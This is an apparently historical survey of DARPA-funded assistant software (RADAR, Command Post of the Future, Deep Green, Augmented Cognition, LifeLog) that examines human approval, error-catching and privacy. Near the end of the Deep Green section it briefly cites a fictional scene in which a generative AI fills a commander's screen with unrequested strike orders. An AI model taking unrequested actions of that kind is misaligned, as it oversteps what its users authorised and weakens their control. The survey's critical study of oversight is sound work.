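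Other components choose the right form, find the Sternwheeler's record and fill in new values. When the user clicks on the task, the email appears on the left of the screen and the form on the right. Orange highlighting marks the words in the email that RADAR used. If the user points at a field, the words used for that field turn a darker orange. A changed field has a thick border, with the old value beside it and a button to restore it.

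In the example, RADAR has wrongly entered "1" for the number of projectors, and the user can restore the old value with one click. The highlighting also helps the user spot omissions, because RADAR has probably missed any relevant sentence with no orange in it. Once the form is right, the user submits it.

Faulring and colleagues wrote Meredith's email to show every feature of the screen and did not run RADAR's language software on it, so the projector mistake is an illustration rather than a recorded error. Freed, Carbonell and colleagues described a simpler case in *RADAR* (2008), in which someone asks a website administrator to change John Doe's phone number. If RADAR gets everything right, the administrator only has to confirm the choice of form and press "Submit". If it gets something wrong, the administrator's correction becomes training data, but a mistake the administrator overlooks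 gives RADAR no correction to learn from.

CALO's users had wanted to see its sources. RADAR went further by displaying each value next to the words it came from, so a user could check the source and RADAR's interpretation of it at the same time.

### Why the classifier missed more than half the tasks

In the last major test, the classifier should have applied 102 task labels to 123 emails. It found 47 of them and wrongly suggested 6 others. Precision is the share of its suggestions that were right, and recall is the share of the real tasks that it found:

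precision = 47 / (47 + 6) ≈ 0.887

recall = 47 / 102 ≈ 0.461

The designers could have raised recall by letting the classifier suggest tasks on weaker evidence, but more of its suggestions would have been wrong. They chose precision because the people in their tests were new to the job and might not recognize a wrong label. Faulring and colleagues worried that too many wrong labels would confuse these users and waste their time.

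Freed and colleagues also argue that approving a correctly filled-in form takes much less effort than repairing a wrong one. If RADAR makes no suggestion, the user does the task by hand, which is no worse than having no assistant.

This argument fits Horvitz's rule for deciding when software should act, and some invented numbers show how much depends on whether users notice mistakes. Suppose a request takes 60 seconds by hand, a correct form takes 10 seconds to approve, and a wrong one takes 90 seconds to notice and repair. A correct suggestion saves 50 seconds and a wrong one wastes 30. RADAR should then make a suggestion whenever it is more than 37.5 percent sure:

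30 / (30 + 50) = 0.375

Now suppose the user approves half of the wrong forms without noticing, and each of these takes ten minutes to sort out later. A wrong suggestion then takes 350 seconds on average, which is 290 more than doing the task by hand:

290 / (290 + 50) ≈ 0.85

The threshold rises to about 85 percent. If users reliably caught mistakes, RADAR could make many doubtful suggestions, but it has to make fewer when users are less able to judge them. Faulring and colleagues expected that experienced workers might do better with higher recall because they could quickly discard wrong suggestions, though too many would still undermine their confidence in the system.

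Users had to find the other 55 tasks themselves. RADAR helped a little by separately listing emails that seemed to contain a conference task it couldn't identify. But because nearly nine in ten of its task suggestions were right, someone who used them every day could easily stop reading the rest of the inbox, where more than half of the work was.

### A schedule that users could ignore

RADAR also suggested an order for the tasks. Its Multitask Coordination Assistant learned this by watching experts do the same kind of work. It learned how long tasks took, which mattered most, and which tended to create further work. For example, after rearranging a conference schedule, the user would need another 20 to 30 minutes to change existing catering and equipment orders. RADAR put this work in the plan before it arose.

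A bar at the bottom of the screen showed the plan as a row of boxes, with wider boxes for longer tasks and orange ones for critical tasks. Users could do tasks in a different order, and RADAR ignored departures that made no real difference. It displayed a warning if a user started a critical task much earlier than the experts had, hadn't started one by the time most experts had, or skipped ahead to a critical task that wasn't next.

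RADAR also adapted the plan to the user's speed by comparing their pace with the experts' and adjusting its time estimates for the remaining tasks. If the work no longer fitted into the time left, it recommended which tasks to skip and moved them to a separate table, but it never stopped the user from doing anything.

Experts were a good standard in the tests, where everyone had the same job. In an ordinary office, a user might have a good reason to leave a critical task until the afternoon, such as waiting for a phone call that RADAR has no record of. Faulring and colleagues planned for the software to keep learning from each user's choices in real use, so it would have needed a way to distinguish a sensible departure from expert practice from a bad habit.

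### A conference in crisis

The team considered testing RADAR on people's own email, but workloads vary too much between people for a fair comparison, and the researchers would have had to protect the privacy of everyone who had written to the participants. They invented a four-day academic conference instead. Its organizer, Blake, is unavailable, and the participant takes over his inbox just as the conference loses many of its rooms.

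Each version of the test had about 120 emails, roughly a third of them irrelevant. According to *The RADAR Test Methodology* (Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues, 2006), undergraduate English majors wrote the messages and gave some senders distinct personalities and bad spelling. In one message that affects the conference, a man asks to have Wednesday free because he has opera tickets for his wedding anniversary. One of the irrelevant messages is from Blake's niece, who asks for help getting cheap tickets to *The Phantom of the Opera*.

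After training, participants worked for two hours on more tasks than they could finish. About 400 people took part in four main studies over three years, and another 300 in interim ones. Outside evaluators designed a score from 0 to 1. The conference schedule counted for two-thirds of the score, and website updates and a briefing for the conference chair counted for one-sixth each. Participants lost points for overspending and for asking too many people to give up rooms they had booked.

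| What participants used | Third-year test | August 2008 test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary office software | 0.409 | Not tested |
| Ordinary software and a human assistant | 0.525 | Not tested |
| RADAR with learning off | 0.534 | 0.550 |
| RADAR with learning on, but no learned schedule advice | Not listed separately | 0.706 |
| RADAR with learning on | 0.705 | 0.754 |

The team's reported 37 percent improvement comes from the 2008 test, in which people scored 0.754 using RADAR with learning and 0.550 using it without learning. That figure therefore measures the benefit of learning. The comparison with ordinary software comes from the third-year test. Freed and colleagues report that people in that test who used RADAR with learning scored 72 percent higher than people who used Outlook, a spreadsheet and web forms.

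RADAR's learned knowledge also reduced mistakes. *Agent-Assisted Task Management that Reduces Email Overload* (Faulring, Myers and colleagues, 2010) reports that novices made about a quarter as many errors with the agents' help as without it.

People who used RADAR with learning also scored 34 percent higher than those who had a human assistant. This doesn't show that RADAR is a better assistant than a person in general, because the two groups had different software. RADAR included a program that could rearrange the whole conference schedule, while the human assistants and the participants they helped had only ordinary software. The human assistants, who belonged to the research team, shared the participant's work and pointed out urgent tasks. Even with learning off, RADAR users scored about the same as people with a human assistant.

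In the 2008 test, schedule advice helped the weakest participants most. A few people scored far below the rest without it, but these very low scores disappeared when participants had the advice, and the standard deviation of scores fell by 44 percent.

These numbers depend partly on the scoring rules. In their 2006 account of a second-year test, Steinfeld and colleagues reported an average score of 0.507 for participants using ordinary software. After the evaluators revised the scoring, *Evaluation of an Integrated Multi-Task Machine Learning System*, by Steinfeld, Bennett and colleagues, reported an average of 0.452 for the same participants. RADAR with learning came first and ordinary software last under both versions, so the ranking is more reliable than the exact percentages.

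The second-year test also shows that help with some tasks can draw attention away from others. Among people whose RADAR had learned, 28 percent wrote the briefing for the chair, compared with 56 percent of those who used a version without learning. Steinfeld and colleagues attribute this to how people chose to divide their time. A user might approve every form correctly and still neglect a task that the software hadn't made easier.

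Much of the benefit of learning in that test came from scheduling and from publishing the schedule on the conference website. RADAR could learn to update the website in batches, and participants relied heavily on this when they were short of time. But batches made approval harder to give carefully. A user who corrects one speaker's phone number can check the whole change, while someone who publishes a new schedule for a conference with more than 130 talks and posters probably can't check every entry. RADAR's rule required approval for actions others could see, but it didn't limit how many changes one approval could cover.

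### What users could judge

How well approval works depends on what the user has to check. Anyone who reads carefully can see whether the number in a form matches the number in an email. Deciding whether an email calls for a particular task takes some knowledge of the job, which novices lacked. Deciding whether to grant a request is harder still. If a stranger asks for a change to John Doe's phone number, RADAR might fill in the form perfectly, and the user could still be wrong to submit it. RADAR's highlighting helped mainly with matching the form to the email.

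There is little evidence on how often users accepted RADAR's wrong suggestions. Freed and colleagues write that users overrode its errors as needed and still did much better than people with ordinary software. Users must therefore have caught enough errors to keep that advantage, but the result doesn't show how many they missed. Faulring and colleagues report a drop in errors, but an overall count doesn't separate users' own mistakes from wrong suggestions they approved.

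The test also gave participants reasons to hurry, because they had too much work and could earn up to $20 in bonuses for finishing parts of it. In the second-year test, experimenters awarded the $4 website bonus if the website's database had changed. Participants didn't know the exact criteria, and mistakes could lower their score, but a wrong phone number had no consequences after the test. Office workers might check more carefully because someone could complain about a mistake, or less carefully after approving hundreds of correct forms. Approval prompts in current agents carry the same risk of careless checking.

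A two-hour test can't show whether trust lasts, or whether people would accept such an assistant at work. *Survey measures for evaluation of cognitive assistants* (Steinfeld, Quinones and colleagues, 2007) reports how participants perceived the software, including how useful and easy to use they found it. In the second-year test, participants rated 28 statements, including "I could trust the software." The team averaged that rating with seven others about working with the software, and the combined rating did not differ significantly between the groups. Participants found RADAR harder to use than ordinary software, which the researchers blamed on known flaws in that version.

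Freed and colleagues report a more favorable reaction. RADAR users were more confident that they had done their tasks well, and rightly believed that they had completed more work. But being confident in their own work after two hours is different from trusting an assistant that has handled their real correspondence for a year. Freed and colleagues thought the biggest unknown was whether users would tolerate poor performance in the early weeks, while the software was still learning. Test participants skipped that stage because they used either a version that had already learned from other people or one with learning turned off.

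The US Navy did use one part of RADAR, its text-classification technology, to sort maintenance reports for F/A-18 fighter aircraft by priority and the kind of work needed. Freed and colleagues describe good results on more than 6,500 of them. This tested the classifier, but it provides little evidence about whether people can catch an assistant's mistakes before approving an action.

None of the comparisons tested the approval rule, because no group used a version of RADAR that could act without asking. The higher scores show that people can benefit from an assistant that works under such a rule, but the rule may have slowed them down or saved them from mistakes. The researchers had written the emails and knew the right answers, so they could have studied this by putting wrong values into some of the forms and counting how many of those values participants submitted.

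## Command support: Command Post of the Future, Deep Green and Augmented Cognition

CALO and RADAR each worked for one person, who could see most of what the software had done. Staff at a military headquarters share information, so one officer's automated change can affect what many others see. DARPA funded three programs for this kind of work. Command Post of the Future gave staff a shared display and left the planning to them. DARPA wanted Deep Green's software to simulate how a commander's plans might turn out. The Augmented Cognition teams measured a person's mental load and adjusted the display to match.

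### Command Post of the Future: a display with few built-in procedures

Command Post of the Future (CPOF) started as a DARPA project on how to design screens for commanders. The Army began using it in 2004 and later deployed thousands of copies. By 2012, hundreds of command posts and forward bases relied on it every day, according to *Learning by Demonstration for a Collaborative Planning Environment* (Myers, Kolojejchick et al., 2012).

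An officer using CPOF dragged units, reports and drawings onto maps and tables, which updated as new data arrived. Several people could work on the same product at once, or watch a colleague's work without interrupting. If an aircraft went down, the staff might put together a "storyboard" with a map, the main details, each section's view of the consequences, and recommended actions. The staff decided what to recommend, using the workspace and data that CPOF supplied.

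This was close to the direct manipulation that Ben Shneiderman had defended, and a small set of gestures worked the same way everywhere. CPOF had few built-in procedures, which made it suitable for many kinds of mission but laborious to use. Even the outline of a storyboard could take many minutes of clicking. Working together through the software also took practice. Bink (2011), in *Training Collaboration for an Army Digital System*, reported that soldiers lost their skill at collaborating in CPOF faster than their other CPOF skills.

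### Learning a procedure from one demonstration

PAL's researchers had a way to automate the clicking without sending a programmer to every unit. Their program LAPDOG records a user doing a task and turns the recording into a procedure for similar tasks. It tries to work out which details should change, whereas an ordinary macro recorder repeats the same actions and would rebuild yesterday's storyboard with yesterday's details.

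Suppose a soldier opens a table of incidents, copies the location of one, marks it on the map and labels the mark. The soldier repeats this for two more incidents and saves the map. LAPDOG replaces the locations with variables, and it can compress the nine middle steps into a loop that runs once for each incident. It also looks for connections missing from the recording. If the soldier reads a place name in a report and types it into a message, the recording shows only the typing. LAPDOG can infer which field of the report the name came from and fill in the message from there next time.

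A single demonstration fits many possible procedures. The soldier may have wanted every incident in the table, only the three newest, or only those in the brigade's area. More demonstrations would help narrow these down, but CPOF's users were generally unwilling to give them, so LAPDOG usually had to infer the procedure from one. It favored using a loop over a fixed series of steps, and reusing a value from an earlier step over asking the user for it. Reusing values makes a procedure quicker to run, but it also removes a question that might have exposed a wrong inference. CALO's Tailor, by contrast, asked users which interpretation was right.

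Users could check a learned procedure only if they could read it. The developers first had LAPDOG record small changes to CPOF's data, such as moving an item to the front of its container. This was easy to build but produced long procedures that were hard to understand. They then added a layer that translated these changes into actions users would recognize, such as centering a map on a unit. A prototype editor displayed procedures in these terms, detected faulty edits and suggested fixes. Loops remained difficult, partly because many users struggled with the idea of repetition. *From Geek to Sleek*, which describes a similar set of tools in a shared command system, reports that combining demonstration with direct instruction let users do more and improved their experience.

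The Army's users found learned procedures much more valuable when the software could start them automatically. A rule could run a procedure at a set time, when a data item changed, or when something changed inside a marked area of the map. For example, it could create the right kind of storyboard as soon as someone recorded a downed aircraft. Rules and procedures together formed larger "work flows" that arranged screens, tracked equipment, notified selected staff, or prepared simple reports for a user to approve and send.

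The reports still required the user's approval, as RADAR's designers wanted for anything other people could notice. The notifications went out automatically, which makes sense for news of a crash, since waiting for approval would delay it. But whoever set up a rule had consented in advance to every notification it would later send. Rules could also set off hundreds of procedures at once, more than any user could have supervised individually. PAL's desktop assistant had run only a few at a time under its user's control, and the developers had to rebuild CPOF's link to the learning software to handle the larger number.

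### Why most soldiers could not teach it

The Army evaluated a prototype in a December 2008 exercise. *Learning By Demonstration to Support Military Planning and Decision Making* (Garvey, Gervasio and colleagues, 2009) concluded that the intended users could work with it effectively. Users stressed that it "saves time and that time equals lives", and the Army recommended building the prototype fully into CPOF.

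The next assessment took place in May 2010 at the National Training Center at Fort Irwin, California, where a unit spent three weeks preparing for deployment. The soldiers could use the learned procedures as much or as little as they liked. Afterwards, they and the experienced observers who oversaw the exercise filled in questionnaires. The Army concluded that the software had significantly improved work in CPOF, in some situations reducing hours of work to minutes, without harming the system's performance. The Army let the unit take the software overseas.

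A realistic mission was a better test of the software's usefulness than CALO's simulated weeks. But the unit had spent months helping to build the procedures it was judging, and questionnaires can't show how often a procedure went wrong without anyone noticing. The detailed account also comes from the developers. DARPA's 2011 budget paper confirms that PAL was used in the exercise but gives no results.

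The developers had planned for two years, but the Army wanted the software in about nine months. The developers had to decide which parts were safe to release. A badly taught procedure might compromise critical data or interfere with the system, and they doubted that most users could foresee such effects. Soldiers changed assignments often, and many had learned CPOF informally from more skilled colleagues.

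The first release therefore let ordinary soldiers run procedures from a library, but not create or change them. Only a small group of "library builders", drawn from support and training staff, could teach new ones. Myers and colleagues call this a difficult decision, because they wanted everyone to have the learning technology. They describe no separate sign-off for each new procedure, so the main check seems to have been the competence of the person who taught it. CALO users could correct procedures they had taught it, but a soldier in Iraq who knew what was wrong with an automatic storyboard would still have to ask someone else to fix it.

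Starting in late summer 2010, a team spent about six months installing the new version, first in Iraq and then in Afghanistan. It stayed two to five weeks at each site, training users and adapting the library to the local unit. The library needed adapting because a learned procedure referred by default to the data of the unit where it was taught. Each data store had its own table of significant events, for example, and a procedure from elsewhere would not work properly until someone redirected it to the right table. For complicated workflows, that person had to understand both the original author's intent and how the new unit stored its data. Human experts adapted the procedures for the first deployment.

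Soldiers took most readily to tools that changed their work the least. The storyboard creator needed only a few clicks and produced something that looked like the handmade version, so a few people could try it while others waited. A more powerful tool for managing reports of significant events did much worse, because its benefits depended on everyone switching at once. Timing also mattered. One unit gave the team a standing ovation, while another that was close to going home had little interest in new processes. Changes to a workflow could reach units within days or weeks, while a new release of CPOF took about 18 months.

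Some newcomers adopted the automation faster than experienced users did, because they had never learned to do the work by hand. Myers and colleagues present this as an advantage, and it was one for speed. But someone who has never built a storyboard by hand will probably find it harder to notice what is missing from an automatic one.

To prepare for wider access, the developers delivered new safeguards for the next release. The software would check permissions and data types to identify procedures that were likely to fail, and would check for loops with unusually many repetitions. The developers also built an editor into CPOF so that users could read and modify procedures. The automatic checks were suited to catching malfunctions, but a procedure that ran without errors could pass them all and still mark the wrong incidents. Someone had to find that kind of mistake by reading the procedure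 or looking at the map.

### Deep Green: people propose, software predicts

While learning by demonstration saved work around a commander's decisions, Deep Green dealt with the decisions themselves. DARPA invited proposals for it on July 16, 2007 (Washington Technology, *DARPA seeks industry ideas for 'Deep Green'*, 2007). The program's manager, the Army officer John Surdu, had served in a brigade headquarters where events often overturned a plan before anyone could carry it out. He wanted officers to keep creating options during an operation so that they would rarely run out. He explained the design in an interview for AFCEA's *Deep Green Helps Warriors Plan Ahead*.

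| Part | Its planned job | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Commander's Associate | Turn sketches and speech into a plan, then display possible futures | Plans for their own side, and ideas about what others might do |
| Blitzkrieg, later SimPath | Play the plans against each other and simulate the outcomes | Military knowledge for the simulation |
| Crystal Ball | Update the likelihood of each future during the battle and flag coming decisions | More options when the software asked for them, and the decisions |

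Before the program began, DARPA also paid for a study of what information these parts would need to exchange. Goldman, Nelson and colleagues (2007), in *Deep Green Seedling Language for Investigating Myriad Eventualities (LIME)*, worked through several imaginary operations. In one, a battalion of Marines is holding a river with three bridges, and a stronger enemy force will arrive in about 30 minutes.

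The commander could defend the bridges, which gives up the initiative but slows the enemy's crossing and inflicts heavy losses. The other plan is to draw the enemy toward the southern bridges while most of the battalion crosses the northern one and attacks from the side. This might destroy the enemy force, but if it fails, far fewer Marines will be left to block the enemy.

The commander enters both plans, and the staff suggest what the enemy might do. Blitzkrieg simulates how the plans could interact under different assumptions, such as the fog clearing, fewer aircraft arriving than requested, or the enemy having spotted the Marines' reconnaissance company. The commander studies the points where good and disastrous outcomes diverge and looks for warning signs that would appear in time to change course.

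Goldman and colleagues acknowledged that the software might paralyze the commander, since it could probably find a disastrous enemy response to every plan. They expected the branching points to prevent this by showing the commander how to recover.

The number of futures grows quickly. In its first phase, Deep Green was to analyze three options for allies and enemies in less than 30 minutes, and by the end of its third phase in three. Three options for each of two sides make nine pairings. If every pairing led to four engagements, each with three possible results, Blitzkrieg would produce

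9 × 3⁴ = 729 futures

No staff could study 729 futures during a battle. Crystal Ball would therefore drop futures that had become very unlikely and add only those that differed in an important way from the ones it already had.

### Who shapes the commander's choice

Surdu said that people would generate the options and make the decisions in Deep Green, unlike in research on computers that generate options for people to choose from. The commander would also decide whether to gather missing information, and the software would turn a plan into orders only after the commander had selected it.

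One objection to computer-generated options is that they limit the commander's choice to the plans the software offers. Defense Industry Daily's *DARPA's Commander's Aid* quotes the agency as saying that leaders in the field generally did not want machine-generated plans. DARPA still intended to fund a few efforts to generate them, starting with "clever mutations" of the plans people had entered. In the long term it wanted options from both the commander and the computer, so Surdu's description fitted the early versions of Deep Green better than its eventual aim.

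Even when people wrote all the plans, the software would determine which consequences they saw. Suppose the commander would lose 1,000 points in a future with a 1 percent chance, and 10 points in a future with a 20 percent chance. The expected losses are 10 and 2 points, so the less likely future matters more, but a program that discards futures by likelihood would remove it first. Crystal Ball also had measures of a future's value and of how many paths led from it to better ones, but DARPA described it as using likelihood to decide which futures to discard. The confidence threshold in DARPA's 2005 plan for PAL had a similar weakness.

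Goldman and colleagues wrote that calculating real likelihoods was impossible, because nobody could enter everything that each side might do. A future marked "1 percent" would have a 1 percent chance only among the possibilities the software had considered. In the river example, the reconnaissance commander wrongly believes that the enemy hasn't seen his company. Deep Green would warn of this only if a person had suggested the possibility or its stored knowledge included it.

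This is also the best argument for letting software suggest options. If only the staff propose enemy plans, the simulation will share their blind spots. Goldman and colleagues thought it very important for Deep Green to consider a wider range of enemy actions than the commander's intelligence officer might assume. Software suggestions about enemy actions could widen the commander's view without limiting the commander's own options, though the software would still have to select which suggestions to display.

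The software's language was another limit. *Encoding Plans Using the Military Scenario Definition Language (MSDL)* (Arcila and Reece, 2010) describes how test plans were prepared for the two teams competing to build Deep Green. Military experts drew and wrote the plans, and the testers converted them by hand into a form the software could read. The experts had to compromise because the software could not process many parts of what a staff normally writes.

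For example, the language had no direct way to make one action depend on a force having "seized" an objective, so the testers defined this as a unit having entered the objective while no enemy platoon was active there. This approximation is sensible, but it replaces an officer's judgment that a place is secure with two conditions that a program can check. Other translations worked better. Many plans committed a reserve force to whichever of two units fell below 70 percent strength, with one unit having priority, and the testers expressed this by checking the strength of both. An officer looking at the simulated result would need to know which parts of the plan the testers had translated faithfully and which they had replaced.

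*Programming Coup D'Oeil* (Gaines, 2010), a paper by a naval officer at the Naval War College, considers how tools like Deep Green would affect command. Gaines expected them to help counter overconfidence and planners' attachment to their own ideas. He also listed dangers, including enemy deception, false positions planted by hackers, and a program that treated sacrificing a brigade to save a division as acceptable. He argued that commanders should never blindly follow such a system's advice.

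Gaines described Deep Green as software that would generate and recommend plans, although Surdu had said that people would generate them. If an officer who had read about the program understood it this way, a tired commander could easily treat the most favorable branch on the screen as a recommendation. In a later fictional scene in Military Strategy Magazine, a generative AI goes further and fills a commander's screen with drafted strike orders nobody requested.

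### The end of the program

DARPA chose BAE Systems and Science Applications International Corporation to build competing versions of Deep Green, with first contracts worth $5.2 million and $6.6 million. By 2010 DARPA had an initial prototype and had tried it with military operators in simulated operations. Surdu had proposed a good test for such trials, whether the software gave enough warning to make a commander and staff more effective than they would be without it. DARPA's budget papers list the exercises but not whether the software met this test.

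In February 2010, DARPA planned to finish moving Deep Green into the Army's command systems during fiscal 2011 and to test it that year against a live, intelligent enemy. A year later, it had postponed both to 2012 and cut the program's budget from $13.7 million to $4.2 million. DARPA's figures for 2009 through 2012 add up to about $45 million. Evidence that the Army ever fielded the complete system is hard to find, and the public record of the program's last years comes almost entirely from DARPA.

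DARPA hoped that Deep Green, like PAL, would reduce the number of staff officers in an operations center. But those officers were to suggest the plans for both sides. A smaller staff would have had fewer plans to enter, making machine-generated options more tempting.

### Augmented Cognition: a display that changes with mental load

Deep Green's software would have left out unlikely futures, whereas the software in Augmented Cognition, which DARPA ran in the early to mid-2000s, left out or delayed information when the user was too busy. The program's teams fitted people with sensors and estimated their mental workload from signals such as brain activity, heart rate and pupil size. When the estimate was high, the software could simplify the screen, switch some information from text to sound, or hold less urgent messages until later.

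The teams first had to find out whether the sensors worked. St. John, Kobus and colleagues (2004) describe a joint test in *Overview of the DARPA Augmented Cognition Technical Integration Experiment*. Participants defended a simulated warship by identifying approaching aircraft and responding to hostile ones. The experimenters varied the difficulty by changing the number of aircraft, and compared 20 bodily measures from different research groups. Eleven detected changes in mental activity during the task.

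That is many more than chance would produce. If none of the measures had worked, a test with the usual 5 percent error rate would have picked out about one. But a measure can distinguish hard periods from easy ones on average and still be unreliable about one person at one moment, and the software has to hide or show information based on those individual readings. The experiment also tested the sensors, not the effects of changing the display. Dylan Schmorrow, a co-author, managed the program for DARPA, so this is partly the sponsor's account.

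An example with invented numbers shows how much accuracy the idea demands. Suppose an operator is overloaded 10 percent of the time, and the sensors classify both overloaded and normal moments correctly 80 percent of the time. The share of the software's interventions that come when the operator really is overloaded is

(0.10 × 0.80) / (0.10 × 0.80 + 0.90 × 0.20) ≈ 31 percent

More than two-thirds of the time, the software would be holding back information from someone who could have dealt with it.

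The operator may not know that this is happening. On an ordinary radar screen, an empty area means the radar has found nothing there. Once software can remove less important aircraft, an empty area might also mean the software has hidden one. An operator may forget this and be too confident that the area is empty, or may waste effort wondering what is missing.

The software could display a count, such as "4 messages waiting". The operator would then know that the picture was incomplete, but not whether any of the four messages mattered. Ranking messages by urgency helps only if their urgency stays the same. A routine report that a friendly aircraft has changed course can wait until an unidentified aircraft appears where the friendly one should now be. An operator who had read the report could connect it to the unidentified aircraft. Software that evaluated each message separately might keep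 the report in the queue while the operator prepared to fire.

Asking for approval, as RADAR did, would put another demand on an already overloaded operator. Operators would instead have to set limits beforehand, as the Electric Elves' users did. They might, for instance, forbid the software to delay any report about a friendly aircraft. A button could also restore the full display at once, but an operator would have little reason to press it without already suspecting that something was missing.

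## LifeLog: the cancelled project to record a person's life

In May 2003, the DARPA office behind PAL asked researchers for LifeLog, a system that would record nearly everything one person saw, heard, read and wrote, and work out from the recordings what the person was doing. PExA, CALO's task assistant, had no method for recognizing what its user was doing at a given moment, and LifeLog might have supplied that knowledge. DARPA cancelled LifeLog in early 2004, while the program's manager was still evaluating proposals.

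People had imagined such records long before LifeLog. In 1945, as *Save Everything* (2007) recounts, Vannevar Bush described the Memex, a machine that would store all its owner's books, records and communications. By 2003 Gordon Bell, a computer scientist at Microsoft, was archiving his own papers, phone calls and web use in a project called MyLifeBits.

### From sensor readings to a diary

The official call for proposals, DARPA's *LifeLog* (2003), covered three kinds of data:

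- **Physical data** came from hardware the user would wear: sights, sounds, location, movement and the state of the body.
- **Transactional data** included email, calendar entries, instant messages, web transactions, recorded phone calls and scanned letters.
- **Context or media data** covered the broadcasts, newspapers, books and websites the user came across, or at least pointers to them.

DARPA wanted software that would automatically turn the recorded data into a diary, not new sensors. The software would build the diary in layers, using an ontology, which is a structured list of the kinds of things and relationships that software can recognize. DARPA's example was a flight from Washington to Boston, and the table below follows that trip from the lowest layer to the highest. The entries in the last two rows are invented, because DARPA described those layers only in general terms.

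| Layer | The Boston trip |
|---|---|
| Raw data | GPS readings, a calendar entry, an airline's email, a call for a taxi |
| Events and states | Taking the taxi, going through airport security |
| Threads and episodes | Taking the 8:30 flight from Reagan National to Logan |
| Routines, habits and relationships | Flying to Boston every month to see the same client |
| Preferences, plans and goals | Prefers early flights, wants to keep the client |

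Combining sources would make the work easier. A GPS reading can place someone at an airport, and the airline's email can identify the flight.

Users would be able to search the diary and replay a moment from years earlier. DARPA also wanted them to be able to ask why the software had behaved as it did and to correct its classifications by hand.

The longer pamphlet for proposers, which survives in Remixxworld's *Flashback DARPA's LifeLog Program* (2009), adds that LifeLog could become part of personal, medical and financial assistants. DARPA's web page for the program, copied by the blogger hidedayo in *ライフログ(hotwired)* (2005), describes it as a step toward a "personal digital partner". An assistant with access to such a diary could have caught a mistake like the forgotten laptop order. But DARPA restricted the first phase to the diary alone and left plans and goals, which an assistant would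 need most, largely to optional later work.

DARPA expected to award up to four contracts of 18 months each. The developers would be the first users, recording themselves for weeks and then on a trip to Washington. DARPA would score the software on the percentage of events it classified correctly and the percentage that needed a category it didn't have. Neither score measured intrusion on privacy, although DARPA invited proposers to suggest further measures.

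### Whose consent counted

One sentence in DARPA's call required bidders to address approval for research on human subjects, privacy, security, copyright and other legal issues. DARPA also listed, as an optional topic for later, how LifeLog should enforce privacy when items carried different restrictions. Its description of the work did not specify who would own the diary.

The LifeLog web page was more reassuring. Safire (2003), in the New York Times column *Dear Darpa Diary*, quoted its promise that users would be "in complete control of their own data-collection efforts", deciding when to turn the sensors on and who would share the data. According to the page, the aim was to "see what I see" rather than to "see me".

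A camera that records what its user sees will mostly record other people. Safire called such a person the "use-ee" and pointed out that the user's consent did not protect them. DARPA's call for proposals discussed other people mainly because their words might be missing from the transcript. Each LifeLog might recognize only its own user's speech well, so DARPA asked how several LifeLogs could share information until each had the whole conversation. Apart from the general requirement about human subjects, the call had no rule about getting the other speakers' permission.

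Having developers test the system on themselves didn't solve this, since a trip to Washington would take them past taxi drivers, airport staff and other passengers. Wider use would have made the problem much larger. Suppose one person in 100 wears a recorder, and someone who has refused to use LifeLog meets 30 people a day at random. The chance that at least one of them is recording is

1 − 0.99³⁰ ≈ 26 percent

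That person would appear in a stranger's diary about two days a week. People had also lost some privacy to the Electric Elves, but they worked in the group that ran the agents and could complain to the designers.

DARPA seems to have made some changes to LifeLog after the first protests. One press headline that hidedayo listed translates roughly as "Pentagon's LifeLog project starts with some revisions", so the May call was probably not DARPA's final position on these questions.

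### The objections and DARPA's answers

Noah Shachtman's Wired article brought LifeLog to public attention in May 2003, and other news outlets soon covered it. The fullest exchange between DARPA and its critics is in *A Diary That Never Sleeps*, an Associated Press report that CBS News published in the following weeks.

John Pike, a defense analyst, said that DARPA had not identified a military application for LifeLog. DARPA officials answered that it could improve commanders' memory and tailor computerized training to how each person learned. Steven Aftergood of the Federation of American Scientists replied that it would collect far more than was needed to improve a general's memory. He told Wired that LifeLog could become "TIA cubed", referring to DARPA's Total Information Awareness program. But he told Reuters that he wasn't prepared to call it illegitimate and that it needed vigilant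 oversight.

James Dempsey of the Center for Democracy and Technology doubted that users would really control their data, because the government could obtain a voluntary diary with a search warrant. DARPA's spokeswoman, Jan Walker, had said that each user could decide who would share the data. An off switch would let users avoid making a recording, but a court could overrule their choice about who saw an existing one.

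Dempsey also worried about the conclusions LifeLog would draw. He asked what story it would write about someone at an airport, who might be there to meet a friend, claim lost luggage or plan an attack. He thought people should at least know when someone was using the software and have the right to correct its account. DARPA planned correction tools for the user, but not for people who appeared in someone else's diary. *LifeLog's Legs* (2003) quotes a more basic doubt from Charles Freund of Reason magazine, who called the idea that lives have a narrative shape "one of our more pleasant cultural delusions". If he was right, software built to find the "threads" of a life would sometimes produce threads that weren't there.

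Walker called the allegation that DARPA was building a machine to spy on people "way off the mark" and said LifeLog was for people who agreed to it. She also said DARPA had no plans for software to analyze several LifeLogs together. That may have been true of the first phase, but the pamphlet mentioned using anonymized data from many diaries to detect epidemics. The program's manager, Douglas Gage, later said that enough recorded lives would amount to "the ontology of a human life".

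Gage gave that account to Trench Art for *Twenty-One Years Ago, the U.S. Military Tried to Record Whole Human Lives*. He complained that critics had treated LifeLog as a system for collecting data, when its purpose was to classify and combine data. He was right about the research. The same article presents DARPA's phrase about exploiting patterns in a user's habits "to ease its task" as a hint of surveillance, but in DARPA's text the task is sorting the user's data. But this defense would hardly have satisfied Dempsey, whose airport example was about classification.

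### Total Information Awareness and the cancellation

DARPA published the LifeLog call at a bad time. Congress had demanded a report on another DARPA program, Total Information Awareness (TIA), which researched ways to search public and private records for signs of terrorism. These records included credit card purchases, airline tickets and medical records, according to *Pentagon's terrorism research lives on at other agencies* (Sniffen, 2004). DARPA had started TIA after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and its director was the retired admiral John Poindexter. The *Report to Congress regarding the Terrorism Information Awareness Program* (2003), which used the program's new name, came out on May 20, 13 days after the LifeLog call. Three days later, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, wrote in a review of the report that it would not be surprised if LifeLog joined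 TIA's "surveillance product line" in a year or two (EFF, 2003).

DARPA denied that LifeLog was connected to TIA, and LifeLog did belong to a different office from Poindexter's, but the two programs were easy to confuse. On September 24, 2003, a congressional committee voted to end funding for TIA and Poindexter's office, and the decision became law with the 2004 defense budget. IEEE Spectrum's *TIA Is Dead* counted LifeLog among TIA's programs and reported that it had also lost its funding, but Gage was still evaluating LifeLog proposals the following winter.

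Anthony Tether, DARPA's director, then cancelled the program. Walker attributed the cancellation to a "change in priorities". Gage thought Tether "had been burnt so badly with TIA" that he wanted no more controversy, and called LifeLog's cancellation "collateral damage". Aftergood called it the path of least resistance. Gage was close to the decision, but he was inferring Tether's motive, and he had lost his program and then his job at DARPA.

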